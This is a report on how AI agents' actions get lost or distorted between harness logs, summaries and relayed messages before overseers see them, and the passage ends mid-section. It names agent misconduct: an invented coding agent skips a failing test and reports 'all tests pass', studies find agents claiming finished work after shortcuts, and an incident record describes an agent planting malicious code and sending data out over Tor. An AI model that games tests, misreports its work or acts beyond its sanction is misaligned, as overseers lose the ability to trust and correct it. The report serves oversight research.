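# How repeated copying, summarizing and relaying of AI outputs distorts what overseers see

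## The path from an AI agent's actions to the person overseeing it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, browse the web or send email. It works over many steps with little help from the person who set the task. An overseer is anyone responsible for judging the agent's conduct, such as that person, a safety team at the company that built the model, an outside auditor or a regulator. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties. Oversight includes auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

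Overseers rarely watch an agent work. They read about it later in stored files, summaries of those files, and messages relayed by other people or models. Each is a copy of something earlier, and copying can lose, change or add information.

A language model on its own only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the harness as software that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. Some researchers call it a "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding systems, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026.

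The harness also keeps the records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step among the harness's standard functions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. The log is the file the harness stores. A transcript is the readable part of the log, made up of the messages, tool calls and tool results in order. A monitor is a model or person that reads transcripts or summaries to flag misconduct. A hop is one step in which a person or model reads a text and rewrites it before passing it on. Copying a file byte for byte isn't a hop, because it doesn't change the wording.

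### One run, ten actions

Take an invented case. A developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in refunds and to make sure the tests pass. (A test is a small program that checks whether the code gives the right answer.) The agent does the following:

1. It lists the project's files.
2. It opens the refund code.
3. It searches for other code that depends on it.
4. It changes the rounding rule.
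5. It runs the 42 tests. One of them, for partial refunds, fails.
6. It opens the failing test.
7. It adds a line that makes the test software skip that test.
8. It runs the tests again: 41 pass, one skipped.
9. It adds a note to the list of changes.
10. It submits the new code.

Nine of these are routine, but the shop would want to know about action 7, because partial refunds may now be wrong and the test that would catch the mistake no longer runs. Such an action is plausible. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program stage by stage, agents usually dismissed a failure in their own tests. Passing those tests was also weak reassurance, since only 52.7% of the stages that ended with them passing also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

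Action 7 begins as a reply in which the model requests an edit to the test file. Normally the harness carries out the edit and logs both the request and the result. But harnesses sometimes reject replies. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected it, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. If that happened at action 7, the agent would try again, and the log would look complete but omit any reason the agent had given in the rejected reply for skipping the test.

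The harness trims long tool output to fit a size limit before the model reads it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) lists this as one of the points where evidence is lost completely. For example, the output of action 8 might lose its last line, the one that mentions a skipped test.

Harnesses also differ in what they keep. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) compares six designs that turn the same history into different records. One keeps repaired steps visible and compresses the failures that preceded them. Another omits evidence if collecting it would exceed the remaining budget. A harness like the first could keep the clean-looking result of action 8 and compress actions 5 to 7 into a phrase.

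Suppose the full log survives, and a model shortens it for the shop's files to "Fixed refund rounding, updated one test, all tests pass." The agent had actually disabled that test. A second system then gathers the day's summaries from thirty agents and sends the head of engineering one line on each. For this run, the line is "Refund rounding fixed, tests pass." Similar relays occur inside agent systems. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on designing rockets with agents, describes a common arrangement in which a parent agent gives a subtask to a child agent and gets back only a summary of the child's final response.

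At the last stage, a person reads the line and moves on, or perhaps opens the transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises reading some transcripts in full but only the start and end of others, to cover more of them. That is reasonable when there are many transcripts, but in this case it would show a file listing at the start and a submitted fix at the end. The procedure also removes incomplete runs before analysis, so if the agent had crashed at action 9, with the test already disabled, the run might never reach a reader.

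### How a copy goes wrong

An omission leaves something out, such as action 7. An alteration changes something, for example by reporting that a failed test passed. Dai and colleagues, who use the same division, call this a rewrite. A fabrication adds something that never happened, such as a claim that the agent asked the developer's permission before skipping the test.

A subtler loss occurs when a summary keeps a fact but drops its qualification. Suppose the agent wrote at action 7 that the failure was "probably unrelated" to the new rounding rule, and that the code should go live "only if finance approves". A summary reading "failure unrelated, ready to go live" mentions the same failure and the same release, but it presents a guess as a finding and a conditional release as an approved one. Omitting the qualifications changes the meaning, yet someone checking only that each topic in the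 original also appears in the summary could easily pass it.

Omission should be the mildest of these faults. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, asks what a set of records can establish about whether a system broke a given rule. Let E be the records and W(E) the set of all complete runs that could have produced them. The verdict is "violation" if every run in W(E) breaks the rule, "no violation" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. Deleting some records, leaving E′, removes constraints on what could have happened, so W(E′) contains every run in W(E) and possibly others. A firm verdict can therefore weaken to "unknown", but it can't change to its opposite.

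In the shop example, the log entry for action 7 shows that a test was disabled. Without that entry, the log is consistent with both honest and dishonest runs, so the right answer is "unknown".

The argument only protects readers who know that something may be missing. Han notes that a missing record does not show that nothing happened, and any claim that the log is complete must be deleted along with the record. The head of engineering gets no warning that "Refund rounding fixed, tests pass" may be incomplete, so they could naturally conclude that nothing went wrong, in which case the omission has reversed the verdict. Alteration and fabrication are worse because a false entry can rule out the run that actually happened, leading even a careful reader who reasons correctly to the wrong answer.

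### When the original is misleading

Even an exact copy of an agent's output can mislead an overseer if the original was misleading. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, but research at Anthropic suggests that this text does not always match the model's actual reasoning. If an agent edits a test because it was told to get the tests passing, but writes "this test is out of date", more accurate copying won't correct the misleading explanation in the log.

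AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things overseers can examine: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes with), its chain of thought, its external actions, and its messages to other agents. Taylor and colleagues judge the chain of thought to be the most informative of the current signals for monitoring, and consider actions alone an insufficient minimum.

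Agents can also misreport what they did, though in one small test most didn't. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) put fourteen configurations of coding agents through six scenarios, three times each, and compared what each agent changed on disk with what it told the user. In their 12 work runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

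From here on, the main subject is accurate originals that are distorted by copying, which is a different problem with different remedies. But the two problems overlap in at least two places. One is the closing report, the agent's final message to the user, where the model whose conduct is in question also writes the account of that conduct. If the message leaves out action 7, a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether the model was concealing something or just being brief.

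The other is any summary that discards the evidence against a misleading statement. Dai and colleagues distinguish an agent's own words, or narration, from the tool output that the harness records. The full log of the refund run contains both the agent's remark that the test is out of date and the output of action 5, in which a partial refund comes out a cent short. Anyone who sees both has reason to doubt the remark. A summary that keeps the remark but drops the output gives the reader only the agent's claim.

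### Why overseers rely on copies

The most obvious reason overseers don't read everything an agent does is that there is too much of it. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 transcripts from agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. Many are as long as a novel, and at an hour each, a full-time reader would need more than three years to read them all. When CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, searched its evaluations for cheating, it judged that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible and used language models to review them.

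Developers have far more to read. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. Staff reviewed the roughly 1,000 conversations that triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from deliberate tests of the system. Through these alerts, people looked at fewer than one run in ten thousand, and only a model read the rest.

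Model readers cost money too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing at 20% during development, which gives a developer a reason to feed its monitors something shorter than the full transcript. Privacy is another reason to cut transcripts, since they can contain customers' names, emails and files. Dubois and colleagues include removing sensitive or personal information in their preparation of logs. If the failing refund test had used a real customer's order, a privacy filter might have deleted the lines that explain the failure.

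Access usually determines how much people outside the company can see. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

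So what arrives depends a good deal on who is asking:

| Overseer | What usually arrives |
|---|---|
| User | The agent's closing report, sometimes with a list of its actions |
| Developer's safety staff | The small share of runs that a monitor has flagged |
| Government evaluator | Full transcripts of its own tests, which software scans first |
| Regulator or outside auditor | Logs and reports that the company hands over |
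| Researchers and the public | Company documents, test scores, published incident reports |

A test score is the most condensed record of an agent's work, reducing each novel-length transcript to a pass or a fail and then averaging the results. AISI warns that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they misreport progress or leave out important information. In AISI's own set of transcripts, one agent refused the task in 10% of attempts, but a pass rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because it refused or because it was unable to do the task.

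Fuller records help. Han asked a language model to identify broken mechanisms in multi-agent systems, meaning failures in the rules for how agents share and use information. It found 26% of them from the systems' public outputs and 63% from internal records, so it missed more than a third even with the fuller records.

Keeping every transcript does not mean that anyone has read them. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent under test had been trying to get malicious code into a public software project, in activity that began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened. After noticing the network traffic, staff went through all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated scanning and expert reading, and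 found unsanctioned actions in ten.

### What auditability requires

Governments and companies have begun to agree on what an overseer should be able to recover about an agent's behaviour. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It includes a companion report on managing agents. Auditability, one of its ten principles, requires that an agent's decisions and actions remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after a run.

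Under this principle, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans it considered and rejected. Users should get an interface where they can inspect what the agent did for them. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the log and make any later changes to it detectable. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the record coherent across all of them. The Consensus treats legibility, whether people can understand the record, as a separate principle. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

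A log that met this standard would contain action 7. But tamper evidence protects only what the harness recorded, and a harness that never logged the edit can still validly seal the incomplete log. Detecting the omission requires an independent record, written by something the harness does not control. A more modest step is to move the log out of the agent's reach. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a collector whose log store and signing key the agent's tools cannot access, though it too captures only the calls that reach it.

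Even when an agent's log is perfect, a summary two steps removed from it can be bad, and an overseer such as the head of engineering reads the summary rather than the log. That reader needs a quick way back to the original. Transect, an open-source tool that AISI (2026) introduced in October, offers evaluators something similar. It helps them follow an agent's work, decide what to look at closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

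## What logging software captures and drops

Before an agent's action appears in a log, the harness has to detect it, turn it into text, cut the text to a size limit, hold it in memory and write it to disk. A person or a program may later delete or overwrite the entry. Information can disappear at any of these steps, often without leaving a visible gap.

SWE-agent's missing replies are one of many counterexamples to some developers' view that modern harnesses log everything. *Agentic process evidence*, for example, says that a modern harness "records the run in full", including prompts, chain of thought, replies and tool results.

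### What the harness records at all

What gets logged depends on where developers put the recording code. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logs of whole runs, of individual calls to models and tools, and of messages between agents. A run-level log of the refund job might contain "started", "tests finished" and "code submitted". The edit that disabled the test would fall between two entries, and the log would not show that anything was missing.

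A log of every call still omits much of what the harness does. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) therefore adds a second trace that records the arguments, results and errors of selected functions inside the harness. TRACE, the test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), stores the complete context that the harness assembles before each model call, the request it sends to the model's provider, and any changes to files. A researcher can then look up what the agent saw instead of guessing from its actions.

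Some omissions are deliberate. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) log the action a model proposes, who approved it, what ran and what changed, but not the chain of thought. They argue that reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be off limits under a provider's contract. The Singapore Consensus, however, asks developers to log the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues also do not aim for a complete record, and they guarantee protection only for events that reach the recorder.

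A log entry can also have blank fields. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes the gateway that carries PayPal's requests to AI models. The underlying proxy software silently discards labels, such as the user's identity, unless an engineer has put their source on an approved list. Without that list, every column that depended on the labels was empty, and only a test of the whole system revealed the problem. Someone reading the log would recognize the gap only if they knew those columns should be full.

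### Cutting text to fit

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* measured what one agent lost when its harness trimmed long tool results. The agent diagnosed deliberately injected faults from recordings of Linux kernel activity. Over 720 runs, its tools returned 11,189 results. The harness trimmed 3,827 of them, about a third, and every cut left broken JSON, a structured text format. The model had room for more text, since the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

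The harness kept the start of each result up to a fixed number of characters and discarded the rest. Because the keys always came in the same order, it cut mostly the same fields each time, and anything stored late in a long result almost never reached the model. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while a neighbouring list reached it in 99.3%. An overseer can therefore learn very little from the overall share of text removed, because what is lost depends on how the cutting rule interacts with the structure of the data.

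A fault that started a new process showed up in the early list, but a fault in a program that was already running showed up only in the late one. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 out of 60 faults of the first kind and 0 to 24 out of 60 of the second.

The researchers checked the mechanism without a model by replaying 864 stored results through two cutting rules. The original rule broke every result above the limit, while a replacement that cuts only between whole records broke none. They also tested a recording from a real deployment, where the tool's listing was 33,370 characters long and the limit was 6,000. The original rule delivered 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which held the evidence of the fault.

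Cutting is one of five boundaries in the study. The agent split its investigation among workers, each with its own subtask and step limit.

| Boundary | What the researchers found | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool to model | The harness cut 34% of results and broke all of them | Destroys evidence |
| Reading to acting | 51% of 554 workers stopped exactly at their step limit | Some work never happens |
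| Acting to keeping history | A higher history limit took one run from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens (units of text) | Raises cost |
| Worker to final verdict | 98 workers passed on nothing | Destroys evidence |
| One run to the next | The researchers turned this off to keep runs independent | Not measured |

The worker hand-off is especially hard to oversee because passing on findings was voluntary. A worker that found something and didn't report it looked the same as one that found nothing.

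The early data can't show whether the cuts made the agent wrong, because the researchers had repaired the cutting rule and added two new analysis tools at the same time. They therefore did 145 controlled runs in which they put the defects back, mostly one at a time. For faults that started a new process, the agent named the culprit in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired rule and in 15 of 15 with the defective one. But with the defective rule, the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, and the agent needed 32 computations instead of 18 to record the same 11 findings. The yield, which the study defines as findings divided by computations, fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

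The researchers then reversed the order of the keys so that the cut would delete the list naming the faulty process. They predicted that accuracy would fall, but the agent again got 15 out of 15, with 76 tool calls and a yield of 0.31. The faulty process was so active, at 14% of all kernel events, that it appeared near the top of every other table the agent made. Reversing the keys without cutting anything left the yield at 0.61.

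So a cut may do no visible harm if the agent can get the evidence another way, but it may do harm if a quiet fault is recorded in only one place. When the researchers repeated the real deployment case, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired rule and 0 of 5 with the bad one. This suggests that the bad rule reduced accuracy, but half of the repaired runs also failed, for unrelated reasons, and the study leaves open whether the rule caused the difference. It also covers only one harness, one model and one kind of task.

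Other agent frameworks also cut tool output. Of the seven the researchers examined, langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool output, so long outputs take up space in the context window instead. Only one framework had a tool that cuts at whole lines and adds a notice that it has done so. Adding the notice takes little effort and lets readers know that something is missing.

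### When the log and the model have different text

When a harness cuts a tool result, it can log the full version, the short version, or both. If it logs only the short version, an overseer can't find out what the tool returned. Logging only the full version makes the agent seem to have ignored evidence it never received. In the refund run, an overseer might blame the agent for overlooking a line about the skipped test when the harness had removed that line. The replays in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* were possible because its transcripts kept both versions. One of the seven frameworks cuts only its own tracing data, so the model can read more than the trace preserves.

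Text can also change after it leaves the harness. For some uses, PayPal's gateway removes personal and payment data from a prompt, or replaces it with reversible placeholders, before the request reaches an outside provider. A harness that logged its outgoing request would store a customer's real name where the model received a placeholder. The gateway also translates requests between vendors' formats.

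Even a model's name can be misleading, because the provider may change the system behind it. TRACE therefore records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports having used.

### Writing under load and failure

Writing to disk takes time, so software often queues log entries in memory and continues working before it stores them. PayPal's gateway originally handled its usage records this way. Sasidharan and colleagues found that the queue silently lost records when it filled up, when retries ran out, when a server shut down, and when a user disconnected early. These records list who called which model and at what cost, not the conversation itself, but a queue of transcripts could fail in the same ways.

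The engineers moved the record to the proxy's own access log, which gets an entry even for interrupted and rejected requests. A crash can still lose a few seconds of entries, but they now know roughly how much they could lose.

Logs can also lose records when several programs write to them at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that writes each decision and action to a shared file. When the system handled cases one after another, the log was complete. With two programs writing at once, 9.66% of records disappeared, rising to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were incomplete or mixed together. The program that read the file skipped malformed lines without warning, so a reader would not see even this evidence of a problem.

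Jing fixed this by letting one writer use the file at a time and forcing each entry onto the disk before continuing. Losses fell to zero in every repeated test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A logging system that passes tests with one agent may therefore fail once several agents share it.

The stricter alternative is to block each action until its record is safely stored. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that works like this:

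1. The agent's software asks the service for permission to make a tool call.
2. The service checks the call against the organisation's rules.
3. It writes its decision to a database and waits for confirmation that the entry is on disk.
4. Only then does it answer.

If the service can't store the decision, it returns an error. By default, the tool call runs anyway, and the agent's software marks it as having run without a decision. An organisation can switch on a stricter setting that stops the call from running.

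Shaw ran the service 70 times, five times under each of 13 kinds of failure and five times with none. The failures included crashes, frozen programs, network cuts and a full disk. Clients received 125,112 decisions, and every one was in the log. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed entries before they reached the disk. Crashes now erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. The log still passed its tamper check every time, because the missing entries were the newest ones and the rest were intact.

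Even the strict design logs decisions rather than the actions the agent took. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client never got an answer, and 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second deadline at which the agent's software would have given up. Under the strict setting, the action stays blocked in either case, even if the log contains an approval for it. An auditor should therefore look elsewhere for proof that an action took place.

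The measured overhead was moderate. At low load, writing the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or about 45%. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, though the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across repetitions. If each agent made one tool call every ten seconds, the median rate would serve nearly 600 agents.

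Each customer has a single ordered log, and entries queue only behind others from the same customer, so customers barely slow each other down. A distant database is a bigger problem. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, the service delivered about one decision per second while clients were requesting 30. The tests all ran on one laptop, so the rates are a rough guide at best.

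In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) tested another prototype, which handled 27,193 requests per second when it answered before forcing records onto the disk, and about 242 when it waited for each one. The median delay rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, though a person watching an agent would hardly notice the difference. The system also issues a signed receipt stating whether the record had reached the disk, which makes the risk of loss explicit.

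### Deleting and overwriting

Even a well-kept log may be deleted before an investigator asks for it. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for errors that surface only in a court case or an annual audit. Shaw notes that a 2026 amendment postponed this duty and the requirement for automatic recording to December 2027 and August 2028.

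In police reports, an edited version can replace the AI's original. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to draft a report from the speech on an officer's recording, without using the video. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies the text into the department's records. Draft One does not keep the original draft after the officer closes the window.

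The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, examined manuals and public records about Axon's AI report-writing tool. EFF (2025) found that the audit log recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the statement, but none of the text. If a report mentions a threatening gesture, nobody can tell from the records whether the officer saw it or the model inferred it from the audio. An Axon product manager said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Another Axon representative compared the tool to a word processor, saying that officers don't have to save every draft they type. But officers write those drafts themselves, while a court reading an AI-assisted report may need to know whether a sentence came from the officer or the model.

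California has since passed a law, Senate Bill 524, that requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the official report, with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on (Policing Insight). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. KVPR (2025), a local radio station, reported that officers must also disclose AI use on every page of a report. According to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, the law covers tools that draft a report's narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation.

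EFF argued before the bill passed that Draft One could not comply with it as designed, while a statement quoted in the California Legislature's analysis claimed that the software already offered everything the bill required. Requesting the first draft of a specific report would test that claim in any given department. California's rule does not apply in Michigan, where understaffed departments were using or considering Draft One in October 2026, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

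## How loss across repeated rewriting is modelled and measured

After a run is logged, people and models rewrite it, and each rewrite can lose more information. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and noise, sets an upper limit on how much a chain of rewrites can preserve. Simple arithmetic can forecast how much a particular chain will preserve, but only if someone has measured its losses properly, which is more difficult than it seems.

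### What a second summary can't recover

Call the log X, a summary of it Y1, and a summary of that summary Y2. If the second writer sees only Y1, the three form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the past only through the item just before it. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(X; Y2) ≤ I(X; Y1)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about X. Rewriting a summary can't add information about the log.

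If a report covers a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the agent disabled a test, and both answers are equally likely at the start, a perfect report carries one bit. If each writer gets the answer wrong one time in ten, the first summary carries 0.53 bits and the second carries 0.32. The second summary can't carry more than 0.53 bits, however careful its writer is. *Quantum information theory* notes that a copy loses no information exactly when a reader could reconstruct the original from it.

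A relay can still make the text longer. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that a channel can create information, but none of the information it creates is about the earlier message. If a model expands "updated one test" into a paragraph on why the test needed updating, the details it adds are guesses.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) extends the point from information to decisions. Anyone who has the original could write the same summary and decide from that alone. So the lowest possible error rate with the original is never higher than with the summary.

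Real readers rarely reach that lowest error rate, especially with a log as long as a novel. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of information that depends on what the reader can compute. An encrypted message contains as much mutual information as the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of it. By this measure, processing can create usable information, so a good summary can help a busy overseer even though it contains less than the log.

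### Going back to the log

The inequality applies only if each writer sees nothing but the previous version. If the second writer can reopen the log, Y2 may contain more about X than Y1 does.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this helps by having language-model agents play 56 small text games with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one life each and left the next player a note of at most 300 characters. Normally an agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own life. In another version, the writer could also read the full record of every earlier life, but the note was still limited to 300 characters.

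On the ten games where passing notes hurt the model gpt-6.1-sol most, rereading raised its average score from 1.65 to 3.47 out of 5. A single agent that kept its whole history scored 4.24, so rereading recovered 70% of the loss. It recovered 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had played all the lives, which suggests changing agents didn't cause the loss. Asking the writer to revise the old note or keep a structured list made little difference.

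Liu picked those ten games because their losses were large. Across all 56, rereading recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that gpt-6.1-sol lost. The games are also artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work. Still, something like the online shop's daily digest should be written from the thirty agents' logs, not from their summaries.

### The information an overseer needs

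The inequality also treats all bits alike. A summary could preserve 99% of the information in the refund log and omit the one line about the disabled test.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives an example of two equally short and accurate reports with different uses. A service centre has room for eleven of its twelve appointments, and an outside provider could take the twelfth. One report gives a yes or no on whether a particular provider is available, and the other on whether any provider is. A "yes" to the narrow question completes the plan at once, while a "yes" to the broad one shows the planner which record to open next. Which report is better depends on whether the planner can go back to the records and what resources that would take.

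Ao and colleagues also separate the risk of error that would remain if a reader made the best possible use of the available reports from the extra risk of using them badly. Rereading a summary or asking a second person to review it can reduce only the extra risk. If the summary leaves out the disabled test, the overseer needs new access to the log.

### Two models of loss

In the simplest forecast, every hop preserves the same share r of the facts still present, so n hops preserve rⁿ of the original facts. If each hop preserves 95%, six hops preserve 0.95⁶ ≈ 73.5%, a loss of more than a quarter.

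*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a version of this for a yes-or-no signal. If each hop multiplies the signal's tilt towards the right answer by γ, then L hops multiply it by γᴸ. In the earlier example, writers were right 90% of the time and wrong 10%, so the tilt was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After two hops the tilt is 0.64, so the answer is right 82% of the time. The paper concludes that a chain helps only if its intermediate steps add new evidence. Mathematicians call the general form a strong data processing inequality. *Characterizing Dependence of Samples along the Langevin Dynamics and Algorithms* (2024) explains that it applies when each step multiplies mutual information by at most a fixed factor below one.

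Constant retention is a strong assumption, because some facts are easier to preserve than others. Suppose half the facts survive every hop and the other half survive each hop with probability 0.9. Average retention at the first hop is again 0.95, but after six hops only 0.77 of the facts remain, and every lost fact comes from the fragile half. If that half includes the awkward details, such as a disabled test, the average overstates how likely they are to survive.

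Loss may also happen mostly at the first encoding, when a writer turns the log into a summary or a set of fields. Later relays are easier because the text is already short and well organized. A chain that preserves 75% of the facts at the first hop and 99.6% at each later one also retains 73.5% after six hops. The two chains look the same if measured only at the end, but a measurement after the first hop would distinguish them.

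| Model of loss | After hop 1 | After hop 6 | Forecast for hop 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant retention of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| Loss mostly at the first encoding | 0.75 | 0.735 | 0.72 |

If e is the retention at the first hop and d the average retention at each later hop, then retention after n hops is e × dⁿ⁻¹. Measuring retention after one hop (R₁) and six hops (R₆) gives e = R₁ and d = (R₆/R₁)^(1/5). When d is about equal to e, the rate of loss is constant, and the remedy is fewer hops. When d is close to 1 and e is well below it, most of the loss occurs at the first encoding, and the remedy is a better first writer.

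Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, reports numbers for both patterns. A 1.5-billion-parameter model relayed twelve-fact briefs. When it wrote prose under an instruction to preserve every fact, retention was 0.962 after one hop and 0.817 after six. That makes d about 0.968, nearly the same as e, so the constant model fits well. When it filled in fixed JSON fields, retention started lower, at 0.800, but fell more slowly, to about 0.753 after six hops, which makes d about 0.988. At these rates, the JSON chain would overtake the prose chain at around the tenth hop. Zeng puts the crossing near hops nine to ten and warns that it lies outside the measured range.

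### Where a long chain ends up

Retention arithmetic describes how much a chain of rewrites loses, but not what replaces the lost content. A second use of Markov chains helps model the replacements by treating each possible version of a message as a state and each rewrite as a random move between states.

Suppose a message can contain only one of two claims, that the agent "disabled" the test or that it "updated" it. Each relay changes "disabled" to "updated" with probability 0.30, because the milder word is more common, and makes the opposite change with probability 0.02. After many relays, "disabled" appears 0.02/(0.02 + 0.30) = 6% of the time, whichever word the log contained. The influence of the starting word is multiplied by 1 − 0.02 − 0.30 = 0.68 at each relay. After six relays, the message contains "disabled" 16% of the time if the log did and just under 6% of the time if it didn't,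 so an overseer who reads "updated" learns very little about which word the log contained.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derived these two-state formulas for learners choosing between two languages and explained what such chains converge to. In their model, each learner sees some data, infers which hypothesis produced it, and generates new data for the next learner. The learners are Bayesian, so they start with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before they see any data. They use the data to update the prior to a posterior, then pick a hypothesis at random according to those updated probabilities.

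The proof is short:

1. Suppose a learner's hypothesis h follows the prior, P(h).
2. The data d that the learner produces then follow the distribution the prior predicts, P(d).
3. The next learner picks a hypothesis according to the posterior, P(h|d).
4. Averaged over all possible data, that choice has probability Σ P(h|d)P(d) = P(h), which is the prior again.

A chain that has reached the prior stays there. If it can also move between all the states and doesn't get stuck in a regular cycle, it converges to the prior from any starting point. The prior acts again at every step, while the first data set is only a single piece of evidence. Convergence doesn't require short messages. A long chain of rewriting models could therefore give an overseer a description of a typical run instead of the one that took place.

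The result depends on conditions that real relays may not meet. If each relay copies perfectly, the original survives unchanged. Griffiths and Kalish also found that when learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the outcome depends on how much information is passed as well as on the prior. Language models aren't ideal Bayesian learners either, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges for neural networks generally. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work that found similar dynamics in non-Bayesian learners. It also describes an experiment in which people learning relationships between two quantities converged on rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain started with.

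Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's repeated rewrites eventually settle. They took 150 opening sentences from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and had four models rephrase each sentence 50 times. The main prompt told the models to preserve all the original meaning. Each rewrite was based only on the previous version of the sentence and the same prompt.

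The result depended mainly on how the model chose its words. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, chains usually began repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences within a few steps. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." With sampling, where the model picks tokens partly at random, chains produced many more distinct sentences. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, generally delays repetition further.

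In one sampled chain, Llama-3.1-8B expanded the five words about the prologue into 36, adding a claim that the prologue offered "essential background information", which nothing in the original supported.

Geng and colleagues extended the sampled chains of one model, GPT-4o-mini, to 500 rewrites. Depending on the collection, 66% to 76% of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps, and 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. The researchers concluded that the chains had not settled into a stable pattern, so eventual convergence on the model's prior may be a poor guide to what happens in a chain of six hops or even 500. Their analysis also shows that repeated rewriting can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and the starting text.

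Neither stability nor diversity measures accuracy. A chain that has stopped changing may be repeating a false sentence. Geng and colleagues counted two sentences as different if a single character differed, so a chain could count as diverse even if it only reworded the same facts.

### Measuring what survived

To see how the usual measures differ, take an invented note about the refund run:

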